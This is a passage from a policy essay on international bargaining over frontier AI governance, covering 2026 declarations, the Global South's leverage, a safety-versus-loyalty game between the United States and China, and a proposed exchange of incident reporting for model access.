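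The population threshold would give the Global South bargaining power. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce about 30% of the world's output but have only about 9% of its people. To reach the threshold, they would need India, or about four countries the size of Brazil, Nigeria or Indonesia. Those governments could ask for affordable computing power and a share in decisions in return for joining. The penalties are less credible, because European governments would be threatening to cut off their largest trading partners and, according to the summary, sanctions may fail once a superpower thinks it is close to winning.

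Governments have been more cautious. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the European Commission, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation before release, and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. The signatories came from both the American and the Chinese groups. They included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, along with three countries in WAICO, namely Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan.

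Twenty countries signed the call for frontier AI control that the Dutch government published, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signatories have roughly 15% of the world's output and 6% of its people. In the call, they say that oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but they offer no money, chips or models.

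Britain, France and Japan did sign a second text in Paris on 9 November, along with Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese lab. According to the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish the results that are safe to share. The developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This promise covers models that nobody sells, which the European law does not, but the declaration has no penalties and sets no limit on capability.

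Some practical work has begun. In October Britain and Canada renewed an agreement to share information on frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and possibly exchange staff, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, a Wall Street Journal report by Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a worldwide agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, Stanciuc reports. No government has yet made chip supplies depend on accepting a limit, but South Korea, like the EU, has binding rules. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations.

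### Would the leaders rather buy loyalty?

The United States and China may have no interest in trading access for safety, because they can trade it for loyalty. When the G7 met in France in June, its leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (News Times, 2026). The meeting fell in the middle of the 18-day ban on Fable and Mythos, which had just shown allies how much they might need such a scheme. The American exports programme excludes Chinese technology, and the draft letter to America's partners would have made them choose between the two countries. China openly asks for less, but the people it trains learn on Chinese systems. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) also finds that the rivalry significantly influences how AI's benefits spread.

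A simple example shows why this is hard to change. Suppose each power has one customer country and can ask it for either safety rules or loyalty. Safety rules in either country are worth 2 to each power, because accidents cross borders. Loyalty is worth 3 to the power that gets it and −2 to its rival. The table shows the result for one of the powers.

| | The rival asks for safety | The rival asks for loyalty |
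|---|---|---|
| This power asks for safety | 4 | 0 |
| This power asks for loyalty | 5 | 1 |

Each seller does better by asking for loyalty, whatever its rival does. Both therefore ask for it and get 1, although each would get 4 if both asked for safety. Customers can change this by insisting on keeping several suppliers, which makes an exclusive relationship harder to get and less valuable. Once loyalty is worth less than 2 to a seller, the seller does better by asking for safety. Cheap open models and new suppliers in India and the Gulf already help customers refuse exclusivity, and customers would have more success if they refused together.

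A power could also ask for both. Washington, for example, might require buyers of American AI to report incidents and secure their data centres as well as avoid Chinese suppliers. That would make those countries somewhat safer, but the rules would bind only the customers. They would not slow the labs in California or Hangzhou, and the rest of the world most needs a bargain that restrains those labs.

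The nuclear treaty shows that rivals can compete for allies and still agree on restraint. Washington and Moscow were arming opposite sides in Vietnam when they presented their identical drafts, because each feared new nuclear powers more than a loss of influence. Neither has conceded much on its own weapons since. A bargain on AI would probably require the same fear in Washington and Beijing. Countries without frontier labs would be wise to secure measurable promises, and early delivery on them, while the two powers still want their signatures.

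A smaller exchange would not have to wait for that. Governments could register large chip clusters on their territory and promptly report serious AI incidents. In return, their hospitals, banks and power companies could get early access to the best models for finding software flaws. This would be a small burden on the labs, and the labs' home countries would benefit too, because an attack on a bank in Nairobi can spread to London or New York. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in space, without asking for China's loyalty.
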